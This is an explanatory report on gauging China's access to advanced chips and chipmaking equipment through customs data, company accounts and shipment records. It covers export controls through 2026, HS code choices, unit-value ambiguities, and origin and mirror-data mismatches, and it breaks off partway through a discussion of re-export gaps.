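# Measuring countries' access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment through trade data

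## What access to chips means and which records bear on it

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. The most advanced chips run phones, weapons and the data centers where companies train artificial intelligence, and very few countries can make them or the machines that produce them. Since 2019 the United States, with partial support from the Netherlands and Japan, has limited what China can buy through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods or require a license for it. Governments want to know whether those controls work and how many chips and machines a country can obtain. No official count of advanced chips by country exists, so researchers make estimates from records kept for other purposes, mainly customs declarations, company accounts, and lists of customers or shipments. Most of the data and disputes about them concern China.

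### How a chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a thin silicon disk called a wafer. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Many of the steps repeat one cycle. A deposition machine lays a thin film over the wafer, a lithography machine prints the circuit pattern by shining ultraviolet light onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the coating leaves it exposed. Between steps, engineers use inspection and measurement machines to catch defects early, because a flaw in a low layer spoils everything above it.

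The industry labels each generation of manufacturing by its node, a figure in nanometers (billionths of a meter). Smaller nodes are more advanced, so 28 nm is old technology and 7 nm is much newer. The figure once gave the size of a real feature on the chip, but it no longer does. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, no industry standard sets how companies assign recent labels or where "mature" technology ends. This makes access harder to measure, because several export rules depend on the node, and the node can't be identified by looking at a shipment.

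Chipmaking equipment makes up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, by IAPS's figures. Prices start at around $5–10 million a machine and reach nearly $400 million for the newest lithography machines, so one machine can add as much to a country's recorded import value as forty cheaper ones. The older generation of lithography machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and prints finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took €6 billion and 17 years of research and development, and it has never sold one to China. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by printing each fine layer in several DUV passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

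ASML is one of five toolmakers that sell most of the world's chipmaking equipment. The others are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes the top firms' lead to their patents and other intellectual property, experienced engineers and working relations with the best fabs. Those relations may be the hardest to copy, because refining a machine takes years of trials on a customer's production line, and Chinese toolmakers have struggled to find fabs willing to accept such trials.

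The machines are also of little use without one another. In 2018, Washington cut off the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua from US technology just after it had built a $6 billion plant. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, recounts that staff from Applied Materials left the same day and that engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed. Although ASML is Dutch and the ban was American, Khan suggests that ASML may have seen little point in supplying lithography machines to a fab that could not get deposition, etching and inspection machines. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019, but import statistics for the preceding months would have shown China rapidly gaining equipment.

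### How AI chips reach their users

AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models, pass through more companies than most goods do. Nvidia designs the best-known ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them. Each large AI chip then goes into a package beside high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed it data. Server makers mount the packages on boards, put the boards into servers and sell the servers to data centers, whose operators may rent out the computing time.

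So the country of the buyer in Nvidia's books, the country where the server is assembled and the country of the eventual user can all differ. A chip can also count as sold long before anyone uses it. The Congressional Research Service notes that resellers such as the US firm Supermicro and the Chinese-controlled firm Lenovo typically hold far more chips than they are currently selling, as a hedge against shortages and rising costs.

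### Five meanings of access

People who disagree about China's access to chips are often measuring different things. The most common measure is the goods a country buys in a year. Chinese customs data show imports of chipmaking equipment rising from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025. US customs data show direct American sales to China peaking at $6.8 billion in 2021 and falling to $2.3 billion in 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports both series and notes that the American one leaves out sales through third countries. The two are compatible, but on its own the Chinese series would suggest that China's access is growing, and the American series that it is shrinking.

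A country's stock of installed equipment is separate from its imports of new equipment. A lithography machine works for many years, so a fab can keep making chips long after its last purchase. The machines still need spare parts, software and visits from engineers, and since 2023–24 the Netherlands has required ASML to seek licenses for servicing some of the DUV machines it has sold to China. Refusing those licenses would reduce the usable stock, but machine import figures would not show it.

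Access can also mean the most advanced item a country can obtain. For China, that is some form of DUV in lithography and, since January 2026, the H200 among Nvidia chips. The US government has refused licenses for the newer Blackwell chips. This measure does not show how many chips or machines a country can obtain.

A country can get better at making chips even while limits on its imports stay the same. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the shock in September 2023 when a Huawei phone was found to contain a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. US rules were meant to keep such fabs from advancing beyond 14 or 16 nm. But IAPS expects China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies in 2026.

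Last is the ability to use computing power located abroad, which a company can rent without importing anything.

These quantities may not rise and fall together. Suppose a country has a single fab. Throughout year 1, foreign governments publicly discuss banning sales of immersion DUV machines to the country. These are the most capable DUV machines, and they print through a film of water. The ban takes effect early in year 2. The figures below are invented. The last row measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

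| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines bought during the year | $2.0 billion | $0.9 billion | down |
| Machines on site at year's end, at purchase price | $7.0 billion | $7.7 billion | up |
| Best lithography machine on sale to the fab | immersion DUV | older DUV | down |
| Advanced wafers made per month | 5,000 | 12,000 | up |
| Computing power the owner rents abroad | none | 2,000 H100e | up |

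Purchases fall by 55% in year 2, partly because of the ban and partly because the fab bought early to beat it. The stock still grows, since $0.9 billion of older-type machines arrive and the fab scraps only $0.2 billion. Output of advanced wafers more than doubles because the machines from year 1 took months to install and tune. Meanwhile the owner, short of AI chips at home, rents some in another country. Someone looking only at imports would mistake the early buying in year 1 for success and the drop in year 2 for collapse. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar opportunity to buy early for real Chinese firms, which can see US rules coming and stockpile equipment and chips.

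### The export controls, 2019 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers most of the American rules. It keeps the Entity List, which names companies that suppliers may not sell to without a license. Under the foreign direct product rule, even a machine or chip made in Japan or Taiwan can need a US license if its maker used American technology to produce it.

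- May 2019. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, joined the Entity List together with 68 affiliates outside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), sellers needed a license for every item within US jurisdiction and could expect a refusal. In the same year Washington persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China. In 2020 the bureau extended the Huawei rules to chips that any fab in the world made for the company with US equipment.
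- December 2020. SMIC followed, on gentler terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, with case-by-case review for the rest. Much equipment serves old and new nodes alike, so "uniquely" left a good deal open.
- October 2022. Washington moved from named companies to the whole country, with controls on advanced chips and on the equipment to make them. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), from the Chinese business news outlet, also lists a ban on "U.S. persons" supporting certain chip production in China, which touched engineers as well as goods. Nvidia could no longer freely sell its A100 and H100 there, and brought out the A800 and H800 with slower links between chips. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own equipment rules from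 2023.
- October 2023. New thresholds, based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the weaker H20.
- December 2024. The bureau added 140 companies to the Entity List and brought in some equipment that serves old and new nodes alike, keeping its strictest equipment limits for 16 named Chinese entities. It also imposed the first China-wide limits on high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that Chinese firms had until then been able to buy it in massive volumes.
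- April 2025. The H20 came under a license requirement, and the bureau at first turned Nvidia down. President Trump reversed that decision over the summer in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026. The bureau moved the more powerful H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The terms included a 25% payment to the US government and testing in the United States before delivery.
- November 2026. A rule in force since the 19th reaches data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, sets out, it also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for US-headquartered buyers. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that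 the Trump administration had never enforced.

As of early December 2026, EUV machines and Blackwell chips remain off limits to China, while a wide range of older equipment remains available. A rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones is on hold until January 10, 2027. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bill to press allied governments into stricter equipment controls. In *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) relays reports from Reuters and Bloomberg that the bill would probably cover the sale and servicing of ASML's immersion DUV machines and that the Dutch government opposes it. The EU's trade chief has also raised concerns, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026).

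China also limits its own imports. It has its own approval process for imports of advanced chips, and the Congressional Research Service reports that an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval in November 2026. China also requires companies that build or expand fabs there to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. A fall in imports could therefore result from US or Chinese restrictions, and the import figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

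### Three families of records

Importers and exporters must declare to customs what a shipment is, what it is worth and where it came from or is going. Governments collect these declarations to charge duties and police the border, and they produce trade statistics as a by-product. They usually publish monthly national totals within weeks. Countries also send their data each month to UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. The British government's *Asymmetries methodology notes* warn that values there often change after publication. Coverage is wide but limited to physical goods. UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics* defines trade statistics as covering goods that enter or leave a country's stock of material resources, which excludes rented computing time.

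Stock-market law requires listed firms to publish accounts for investors, but privately held firms do not have to publish anything. The large toolmakers and chip designers report every quarter, generally a few weeks after it ends, and many split their revenue by country or region using a method they choose themselves. Around mid-2025 Nvidia reportedly changed its method, which moved most of its Singapore sales into the US figure and made shipments to Singapore hard for outsiders to follow.

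Customer and shipment records, such as shipping documents, license applications and evidence from enforcement cases, name the parties to a sale. Carriers, sellers and officials create them to move goods or satisfy regulators, and the public sees them late, in part or never. In November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license applications for Nvidia and AMD chips covering December 2025 to May 2026, so the newest were about six months old. These records add the name of the final recipient to what trade totals show. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments, worth about $126 million, to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary. In national trade totals, those shipments would have appeared as ordinary trade with South Korea.

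An HS code is the number customs offices use to classify a product under the international Harmonized System. The country of origin is the country where a good was made, as defined by customs rules. The country of consignment is the country that dispatched the good to the importer, regardless of where it was made. A re-export is the export of a foreign-made good from a country it passed through without substantial change. Mirror data are the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade flow.

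TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. On the licensed route to China, the chip enters the United States for testing and leaves as a re-export. UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) recommend that importers record the country of origin and exporters the last known destination. If both countries comply, the United States records a re-export to China, while China records an import from Taiwan. The US–China mirror data then disagree by the chip's full value, even though both countries reported correctly. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) examines the same mismatch for semiconductors that pass through the United States on their way to Mexico.

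## What customs codes for chipmaking equipment count

China's customs office calculates its import figures for chipmaking equipment by adding up the declarations under each HS code. How well the totals measure access to equipment therefore depends mostly on which machines share a code.

### From a shipment to a statistic

A fab in Shanghai that imports an i-line lithography machine, which uses ultraviolet light of a longer wavelength than DUV and prints coarser patterns, first has to find the machine's customs code. Countries that use the Harmonized System share the first six digits. The first four digits are the heading, and heading 8486 covers machines "used solely or principally" for making wafers, chips or flat-panel displays, according to WCO Trade Tools' *Système harmonisé*, a World Customs Organization database. A machine that fits this heading belongs there even if it also fits another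 one, according to HS Code Atlas' *HS Code for IC manufacturing machine*, a private classification guide. Two more digits give 8486.20, for machines that make semiconductor devices or integrated circuits.

China adds its own digits. The eight-digit code 8486.20.39 covers lithography equipment other than "step-and-repeat" machines, which expose one patch of the wafer at a time. The ten-digit code 8486.20.39.10 covers only i-line machines. Customs creates ten-digit codes when, for example, a tax rule applies to only part of an eight-digit line, according to *关于执行 2023 年关税调整方案等政策的公告* (2022), a notice on tariff changes for 2023 from China's General Administration of Customs.

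Importers of i-line machines declare both the number of machines and their weight in kilograms. *制造半导体器件或集成电路用的 I 线光刻机*, an entry in an unofficial tariff database, lists these units, a normal import duty of zero and a value-added tax of 13%. Because the duty is zero, importers have little reason to choose a wrong code on purpose, but customs officers also have little reason to look for honest mistakes, which cost the government nothing.

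The declared value is the price plus freight and insurance to the Chinese border. Contracts may be in yen or euros, so exchange rates affect the totals. When the yen weakens, a machine with an unchanged yen price adds fewer dollars to the total. Dai and Lin (2026), in *Japan Semi Equipment*, a note from the brokerage Bernstein, put Japanese toolmakers' share of China's equipment imports at 26% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and attributed much of the decline to the weak yen.

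Customs also assigns each import to a month and a place. The month is when the goods clear customs, which may be long after the order and well before the machine is running. The place can be where the importing company is registered, and the machine may go somewhere else. People's Daily's *Beijing's Imports and Exports of Goods Hit Record Highs in H1 2026* puts the capital's imports of chipmaking equipment at 23.43 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 124.7% on a year earlier, and its grain imports at 43.93 billion yuan. Beijing has no seaport, and the grain figure probably reflects the state trading companies headquartered there. Some of the equipment may likewise have gone to fabs in other provinces. Local figures are more convincing when they match what is known about fab construction. *China Analysis* (2026), by the chip research firm TechInsights, found equipment imports increasingly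 concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, which are all major fab locations.

### The six codes

No single code covers chipmaking equipment, so analysts have to choose a set of codes. Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, uses six that mainly cover such equipment. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) explains the method. Most of the definitions below come from WCO Trade Tools' *Harmonized System* and the UN Statistics Division's *Classification Detail*.

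| HS code | What it covers | What else gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 8486.10 | Machines for making wafers and boules, the crystal cylinders that manufacturers slice into wafers | Machines for solar-grade silicon |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making chips and other semiconductor devices | Machines for solar cells and LEDs |
| 8486.40 | Machines for making masks (the stencils for lithography), assembling chips or handling wafers | Little that is unrelated to chips, but much that is unrelated to wafer processing |
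| 8486.90 | Parts and accessories for the whole heading | Parts of flat-panel machines |
| 9030.82 | Instruments for testing wafers and chips electrically | Testers for simple devices as well as advanced chips |
| 9031.41 | Optical instruments for inspecting wafers, chips and masks | Instruments for old and new nodes alike |

The codes include solar machinery because solar cells are semiconductor devices. Silverado leaves out 8486.30, the code for flat-panel machines, but still counts their parts because 8486.90 groups them with parts for other machines. The two codes beginning with 90 belong to the Harmonized System's chapter on instruments, which covers measuring and inspection equipment even if only fabs would buy it, so an analyst who used heading 8486 alone would miss most of what a company like KLA sells.

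David and Stewart warn that the six codes also miss some equipment. General-purpose vacuum pumps have their own code, and so do electron microscopes, which fabs use to measure features too small for optical instruments. Large machines are hard to classify because they travel in many crates. Customs can treat crates that arrive together as one machine, but may count a module that arrives separately as a part. Code 8486.90 therefore mixes spare parts for installed machines, pieces of new ones and components that Chinese toolmakers build into their own products. A rise in trade under this code could mean that foreign machines are wearing out or that Chinese ones are selling well.

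The errors that David and Stewart could measure are small. In 2023, China's $42.5 billion of imports under these codes included $244 million of Chinese goods returning to the country, about 0.6% of the total. Other countries reported $42.3 billion of exports to China under the same codes, so exporters and importers seem to classify these goods similarly, although the figures for individual trading partners match less well. Nobody has published the share of these imports that is solar manufacturing equipment. Chinese companies are the world's largest producers of that equipment, which suggests that solar firms in China can buy much of what they need at home and that solar equipment distorts the import figures only modestly.

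The choice of codes can affect the figures far more than errors within the codes do. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* cites a Nikkei analysis of Chinese customs data that put China's direct equipment imports from the United States at about $2 billion in 2025. Silverado, also using Chinese data, put the American share at 9% that year, which works out to $4.6 billion. Nikkei probably used a narrower set of codes. In 2023 the United States was China's largest supplier of parts and one of its three largest suppliers of optical inspection instruments, so leaving out those two codes would shrink the American figure more than most other countries' figures. The Congressional Research Service's total for 2025, $50.4 billion, is much closer to Silverado's.

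### What China's eight-digit lines add

Six-digit data can't separate a lithography machine from an etching machine, because both fall under 8486.20. The Japanese tariff on kanzei.or.jp, the Japan Tariff Association's website, has just one line for that whole code. So does the American tariff, as shown in TariffLens' *Machines and apparatus for the manufacture of semiconductor devices*. China divides the code much further:

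- 8486.20.10: heat treatment
- 8486.20.21: chemical vapor deposition, which grows a film from reacting gases
- 8486.20.22: physical vapor deposition, which coats the wafer with atoms from a solid source
- 8486.20.29: other film deposition
- 8486.20.31: step-and-repeat lithography
- 8486.20.39: other lithography
- 8486.20.41: dry plasma etching, which removes material with an electrically charged gas
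- 8486.20.49: other etching and stripping

Ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, also have a line of their own.

Using these lines, David and Stewart found that lithography was the biggest driver of the growth in 2023 and that the main supplying country differed by type of machine. A fab needs a balanced set of machines, so the breakdown can hint at bottlenecks. If lithography imports rose sharply for two years while etching and deposition imports stayed flat, for example, buyers might be stockpiling lithography machines or replacing imports of the other types with Chinese machines. It would be harder to argue that they were equipping ordinary new fabs with imports.

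Customs categories don't always match how equipment is used. China's tariff line specifically for chemical mechanical polishers, which grind surfaces flat, is under 8486.10, the code for wafer-making equipment. Chip fabs also use these polishers to flatten one layer before adding the next. An analyst who treated 8486.10 as equipment for wafer suppliers could therefore miss some fab equipment.

### Record imports through 2025, and a confusing 2026

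China's imports under the six codes reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). The figures are official Chinese data from the database Global Trade Tracker. Silverado describes an almost fivefold increase over a decade, which implies a starting point of a little over $10 billion. Lithography remained the largest category.

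The previous record was $49.2 billion in 2024, as reported in Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025). That edition gives the increase over 2023 as 17%, but it would be 16% from the $42.5 billion originally reported for 2023. A later revision to the 2023 data may explain the difference, which is trivial here but is a reason to take a whole series from one download instead of combining figures from successive reports.

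Industry sales data provide a rough check on the customs figures. SEAJ's *2025年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比15％増の1,351億ドル* (2026), a release from the Japanese equipment makers' association, draws on monthly reports from more than 95 companies worldwide and puts sales to China at $49.55 billion in 2024 and $49.31 billion in 2025. The two sources needn't agree exactly, since customs values include freight and some solar machinery. Imports rose 4% in 2025 while sales fell slightly, so it is safer to call the year a plateau than a surge. World sales grew 15%, so China's share fell from 42% to 37% even as its imports set a record.

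The growth rates for 2026 cover different sets of equipment and are hard to reconcile. *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China's imports of wafer-fab equipment fell 7% in April from a year earlier, and that imports of deposition machines rose only 1% for the year to date. But People's Daily Online's *10月进口增速再超出口，中国市场在买啥？* (2026) reports that imports of 13 main types of chip equipment rose 50.6% in January–September. If imports were unchanged from a year earlier over the first four months, and 2025's imports were spread evenly across the year, imports over the next five months would have to be about 91% higher than a year earlier to produce that increase.

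Something like that may have happened. The industry association SEMI (2026) reported that worldwide equipment billings in the third quarter were 45% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of demand for AI. But the two sets of equipment also differ, because the 13 types include wire bonders, which connect a finished chip to its package with fine wires. A wafer-fab total would leave out wire bonders, whose imports rose 106.7%. Multiplying Silverado's $51.1 billion by 1.506 would therefore not give a sound estimate for 2026.

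### Why the total does not measure advanced capability

A country's equipment imports mostly track how much fab capacity it is building or re-equipping with foreign machines, whatever those fabs produce. By David and Stewart's count, China imported $42.5 billion of equipment in 2023 and Taiwan imported $28.0 billion, even though Taiwan, not China, makes the world's most advanced chips. Japan has a large chip industry but imported only $6.4 billion, partly because its fabs can buy so many machines at home.

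None of the published customs lines identifies a process node, and many of the machines aren't specific to one. An immersion DUV machine that prints 28 nm chips can also print much finer ones in repeated passes. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that SMIC has made a line of AI chips for Huawei without EUV, in addition to its 7 nm phone processor. Etching and deposition machines can often work across several nodes too.

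Silverado interprets the record imports as a build-out of "foundational" capacity, meaning 28 nm and older. This is plausible, but it rests on market forecasts and Silverado's knowledge of Chinese fabs, and the machines would fall under the same customs codes if some of them went to advanced lines. Press reports from the time are consistent with Silverado's interpretation. Taipei Times (2024) reported that Chinese companies bought more lower-end equipment after the controls tightened and that ASML's sales to China consisted of unrestricted older systems. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, gives a more worrying account, in which Chinese firms are "aggressively acquiring" advanced DUV machines that the rules deny only to named companies. These accounts may partly describe the same machines, since a DUV system can be older than EUV, legal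 to sell to most Chinese buyers and still good enough to make advanced chips.

The import totals also don't show who owns the plants that receive the equipment. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi, and TSMC runs a fab in Nanjing. Equipment imported for these foreign-owned plants counts toward China's total, just as equipment for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC does. If a Korean company upgraded its fab in China, the total could rise by billions of dollars even if Chinese chipmakers received none of the equipment.

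A falling total would also be ambiguous. Silverado's 2025 edition reports that Chinese toolmakers' revenue had risen steadily over four years. If a fab replaces an imported etching machine with a Chinese one that works equally well, imports fall but the fab's ability to make chips stays the same.

The monthly data for 2023 also look much like stockpiling ahead of a ban. David and Stewart found that imports in the first half of the year were below those of early 2022, then rose sharply in the second half. Japan's new controls took effect in July, the Dutch ones in September and the updated American ones in November. The increase from the Netherlands was particularly large, as one would expect if buyers were worried about losing access to lithography machines.

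However, timing alone can't prove why firms bought the equipment. If they had only moved purchases forward, imports should have slumped afterwards, but they rose in 2024 and again in 2025. In July 2024, almost a year after the Dutch controls began, Dutch exports to China passed $2 billion for only the second time on record, the Taipei Times reported. Chinese firms were probably both stockpiling, because they kept expecting new bans, and filling new fabs. A two- or three-year average corrects for purchases that were only moved forward, but not for stockpiling that continues for years.

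The same difficulty arises in 2026. In April, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would tighten equipment controls. A House committee approved it on April 22, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by July 22, according to *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The bill gave Chinese buyers a reason to order early while AI demand was increasing equipment purchases worldwide. Comparing China with countries that face no such threat helps a little. SemiAnalysis found that South Korea's imports of wafer-fab equipment were up 68% in April, so a 50% jump in another country's imports isn't necessarily due to stockpiling.

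### What average prices can prove about lithography machines

To judge whether China is buying better machines, and not just more of them, analysts often calculate a unit value, which is the value of imports divided by the number of units. *China's high-end lithography imports shrink, unit prices soar*, a 2025 article from the Taiwanese technology news outlet DIGITIMES, reported that unit prices had risen sharply and described a shift toward "fewer but higher-end" equipment. That may well be right, but average prices can jump even if China doesn't buy more of the best machines.

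In a hypothetical example, a country imports i-line machines at $5 million each, dry DUV machines (which print through air instead of water) at $15 million and immersion DUV machines at $70 million. It imports 100 machines in year 1 and 50 in year 2. The published statistics give only the number of machines and their total value, and three different mixes would produce the same figures for year 2.

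| | I-line | Dry DUV | Immersion DUV | All machines | Total value | Unit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | $1,450 million | $14.5 million |
| Year 2, mix A | 9 | 33 | 8 | 50 | $1,100 million | $22 million |
| Year 2, mix B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | $1,100 million | $22 million |
| Year 2, mix C | 31 | 7 | 12 | 50 | $1,100 million | $22 million |

The unit value rises by 52% in all three possible mixes, but purchases of immersion machines fall in mix A, stay level in mix B and rise in mix C. In mix B, the whole increase comes from importing fewer cheap machines, perhaps because Chinese toolmakers have begun to supply them. "Fewer but higher-end" would fairly describe the average import in that case, but the fab owners would have obtained no more high-end machines than before.

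The unit value does limit how many immersion machines there could be. If no dry machine costs more than $15 million, 50 dry machines would be worth at most $750 million. The remaining $350 million requires at least seven immersion machines, since each adds $55 million when it replaces a dry one. There can't be more than 15, because 16 would cost $1,120 million. So an analyst who knows the price of an immersion machine and the maximum price of the others can say that the country bought between seven and 15. The analyst can then tell whether sales have stopped altogether, but not whether they grew from ten.

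Unit values in real data are harder to interpret. If the euro gains 10% against the dollar, the dollar unit value of a Dutch machine with a fixed euro price rises by 10%. Used machines fall under the same codes as new ones but sell for a fraction of the price. In a month with few arrivals, one extra immersion machine can change the average substantially, so annual figures are more reliable than monthly ones.

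A change in how brokers classify machines can also make unit values jump. China's two lithography lines differ in how the machine moves across the wafer, and step-and-repeat machines range from cheap packaging equipment to DUV systems. If brokers had been declaring some cheap step-and-repeat machines under 8486.20.39 and then switched to the correct line, the unit value of 8486.20.39 would rise sharply even though the imports themselves had not changed. Adding together the two lines' values and quantities before dividing avoids this problem.

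Immersion machines are heavier than i-line machines, so a shift toward them should raise the average weight as well as the average price. If only the price rises, a currency movement or a general price increase is the more likely explanation.

China's ten-digit customs codes under 8486.20.39 separate i-line, dry DUV, immersion DUV and EUV machines, and importers declare the number of each. Chinese customs officials can therefore count each type directly, without inferring it. The public statistics stop at eight digits, so they don't separate these types.

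## Where equipment came from: origin, transit countries and mismatched records

China's import statistics also assign each machine to a country, often not the one where the toolmaker is based. Suppose an American company designs an etching machine in California, sends $2 million of parts to its plant in Malaysia and assembles the machine there. The machine then travels by truck to Singapore and by air to Shanghai, and the Chinese fab pays $5 million for it.

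US statistics then show $2 million of parts going to Malaysia, and Chinese statistics show a machine from Malaysia. Malaysian statistics show an export to China if the exporter declared the final destination, or to Singapore if it didn't. Singapore's statistics may show a re-export to China, or nothing if the machine crossed the country on a single transport document. All of these records can be correct even though none shows an American machine going to China.

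### Origin and consignment

Chinese customs officers determine a machine's origin using the State Council's 2004 regulation on the origin of traded goods, *中华人民共和国进出口货物原产地条例*. If several countries contributed to a product, its origin is the last country that substantially transformed it. The main test is whether the work there changed the product's tariff classification. If that test doesn't reflect the transformation, officers can consider how much value the work added or whether it gave the product its essential character.

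The tariff test is hard to apply to chipmaking equipment. Parts fall under 8486.90 and finished etching machines under 8486.20, so assembly changes the six-digit code but not the four-digit heading. The regulation requires a change at "a certain level" of the tariff and leaves the detail to the customs office and the commerce ministry. A plant that builds a machine from motors, pumps and sheet metal, which have their own headings, would meet the test more easily than one that assembles finished modules.

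Origin under these tests does not depend on the toolmaker's nationality or on who owns its patents. Under the same regulation, spare parts that arrive with a machine in normal quantities and share its classification take the machine's origin, so American spares packed with a Malaysian machine count as Malaysian.

The country of consignment depends on how the goods were sold and shipped. The Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department's *How to Complete and Lodge Import/Export Declarations* defines the exporting country as the one that first dispatched the goods to Hong Kong, provided no commercial transaction took place on the way. Under this definition, a Dutch-made machine that spends a week in a Singapore warehouse on its way to Hong Kong is still consigned from the Netherlands. If a Singapore dealer buys the machine during that week and sells it on, the country of consignment becomes Singapore,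 but the country of origin is still the Netherlands.

The four customs territories that matter most here apply these rules differently:

| Territory | Country shown for imports | Country shown for exports |
|---|---|---|
| China | Origin, with country of dispatch also on record | Final destination, with country of arrival also on record |
| United States | Origin | Ultimate destination, as far as the exporter knows it |
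| Singapore | Origin | Where the exporter expects someone to use the goods |
| Hong Kong | Origin and consignment | Consignment |

China's entries are based on the State Council's regulation on customs statistics, *中华人民共和国海关统计条例* (2005). Customs officers record both the country of origin and the country of shipment for each import, but the standard statistics by partner country use origin. According to UN Comtrade, China applies this rule even to its own products when they return through Hong Kong, so it records imports from itself.

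Enterprise Singapore, the government agency that has published the trade data, gives Singapore's rules in its *Glossary*. Goods repacked or sorted in Singapore still count as re-exports, while goods assembled there count as domestic exports even if the parts came from abroad. Hong Kong's practice is less common. Wang (2006), a Hong Kong government statistician, explains in the presentation *General Trade and Re-exports* that the territory doesn't compile exports by last known destination. But it does publish re-exports by country of origin, so an analyst can look for American or Israeli goods that passed through on their way to the mainland.

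None of these countries counts cargo that only changes ships or planes under a through bill of lading, a transport document covering the whole journey. Large amounts of equipment could pass through Singapore this way without appearing in its trade statistics.

### Comparing both sides of a trade

Analysts can check an import figure against the exporting country's mirror data. If *M* is what China reports importing from a partner and *X* is what the partner reports exporting to China, the gap and the relative gap are:

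*G* = *M* − *X*

*g* = (*M* − *X*) / *X*

A positive gap means that China reported more than its partner did. Several ordinary causes push the gap up or down, and it helps to write them separately:

*G* = *F* + *L* + *V* − *P* + *E*

- *F* is freight and insurance, which import values normally include and export values don't.
- *L* is the effect of time lags: goods that left last year and arrived this year, minus goods that left this year and haven't arrived yet.
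- *V* is the value of goods made in the partner country that reached China through somewhere else, and that the partner recorded as exports to that other place.
- *P* is the value of goods made elsewhere that the partner re-exported to China.
- *E* covers everything else, including different codes, free-trade zones, secrecy rules and plain mistakes.

Two countries' trade totals can be close even when much of the trade is indirect. Suppose a partner reports $1,000 million of exports to China, of which $200 million are re-exports of other countries' goods. Freight adds $20 million. Goods worth $50 million that were shipped the previous year arrive this year, but $80 million are still in transit at year's end. Another $150 million of the partner's own products reach China through Hong Kong. China should then report 1,000 + 20 − 30 + 150 − 200 = $940 million. That is only $60 million, or 6%,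 below the partner's figure, although the two countries recorded $350 million of indirect trade differently.

The time lag is usually minor over a whole year. The Singapore Department of Statistics' *Discrepancies in Bilateral Trade Statistics* (2005) gives the example of a $10 million shipment that leaves the United States on December 31 and reaches Singapore a week later. The shipment adds $10 million to the gap between the two countries' figures in one direction in the first year, and the same amount in the other direction in the second. A single late flight could matter much more in monthly data on lithography machines. Goods can also sit in a customs warehouse for months before one of the two countries counts them.

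Re-exports produce the largest gaps. In 2004, Hong Kong reported $114 billion of exports to China, but China reported $11.8 billion of imports from Hong Kong. About 96% of Hong Kong's figure was re-exports, which China mostly recorded as imports from the countries where the goods were made.

Singapore's figures for that year show why the gap between the exporter's and importer's records is an unreliable estimate of re-exports. Singapore reported $15.4 billion of exports to China, including $7.0 billion of re-exports. If re-exports had been the only cause of the gap, China's figure would have been about $7 billion lower than Singapore's. It was only $1.4 billion lower, probably because other differences, such as Singaporean goods arriving through Hong Kong, offset most of the effect of re-exports.

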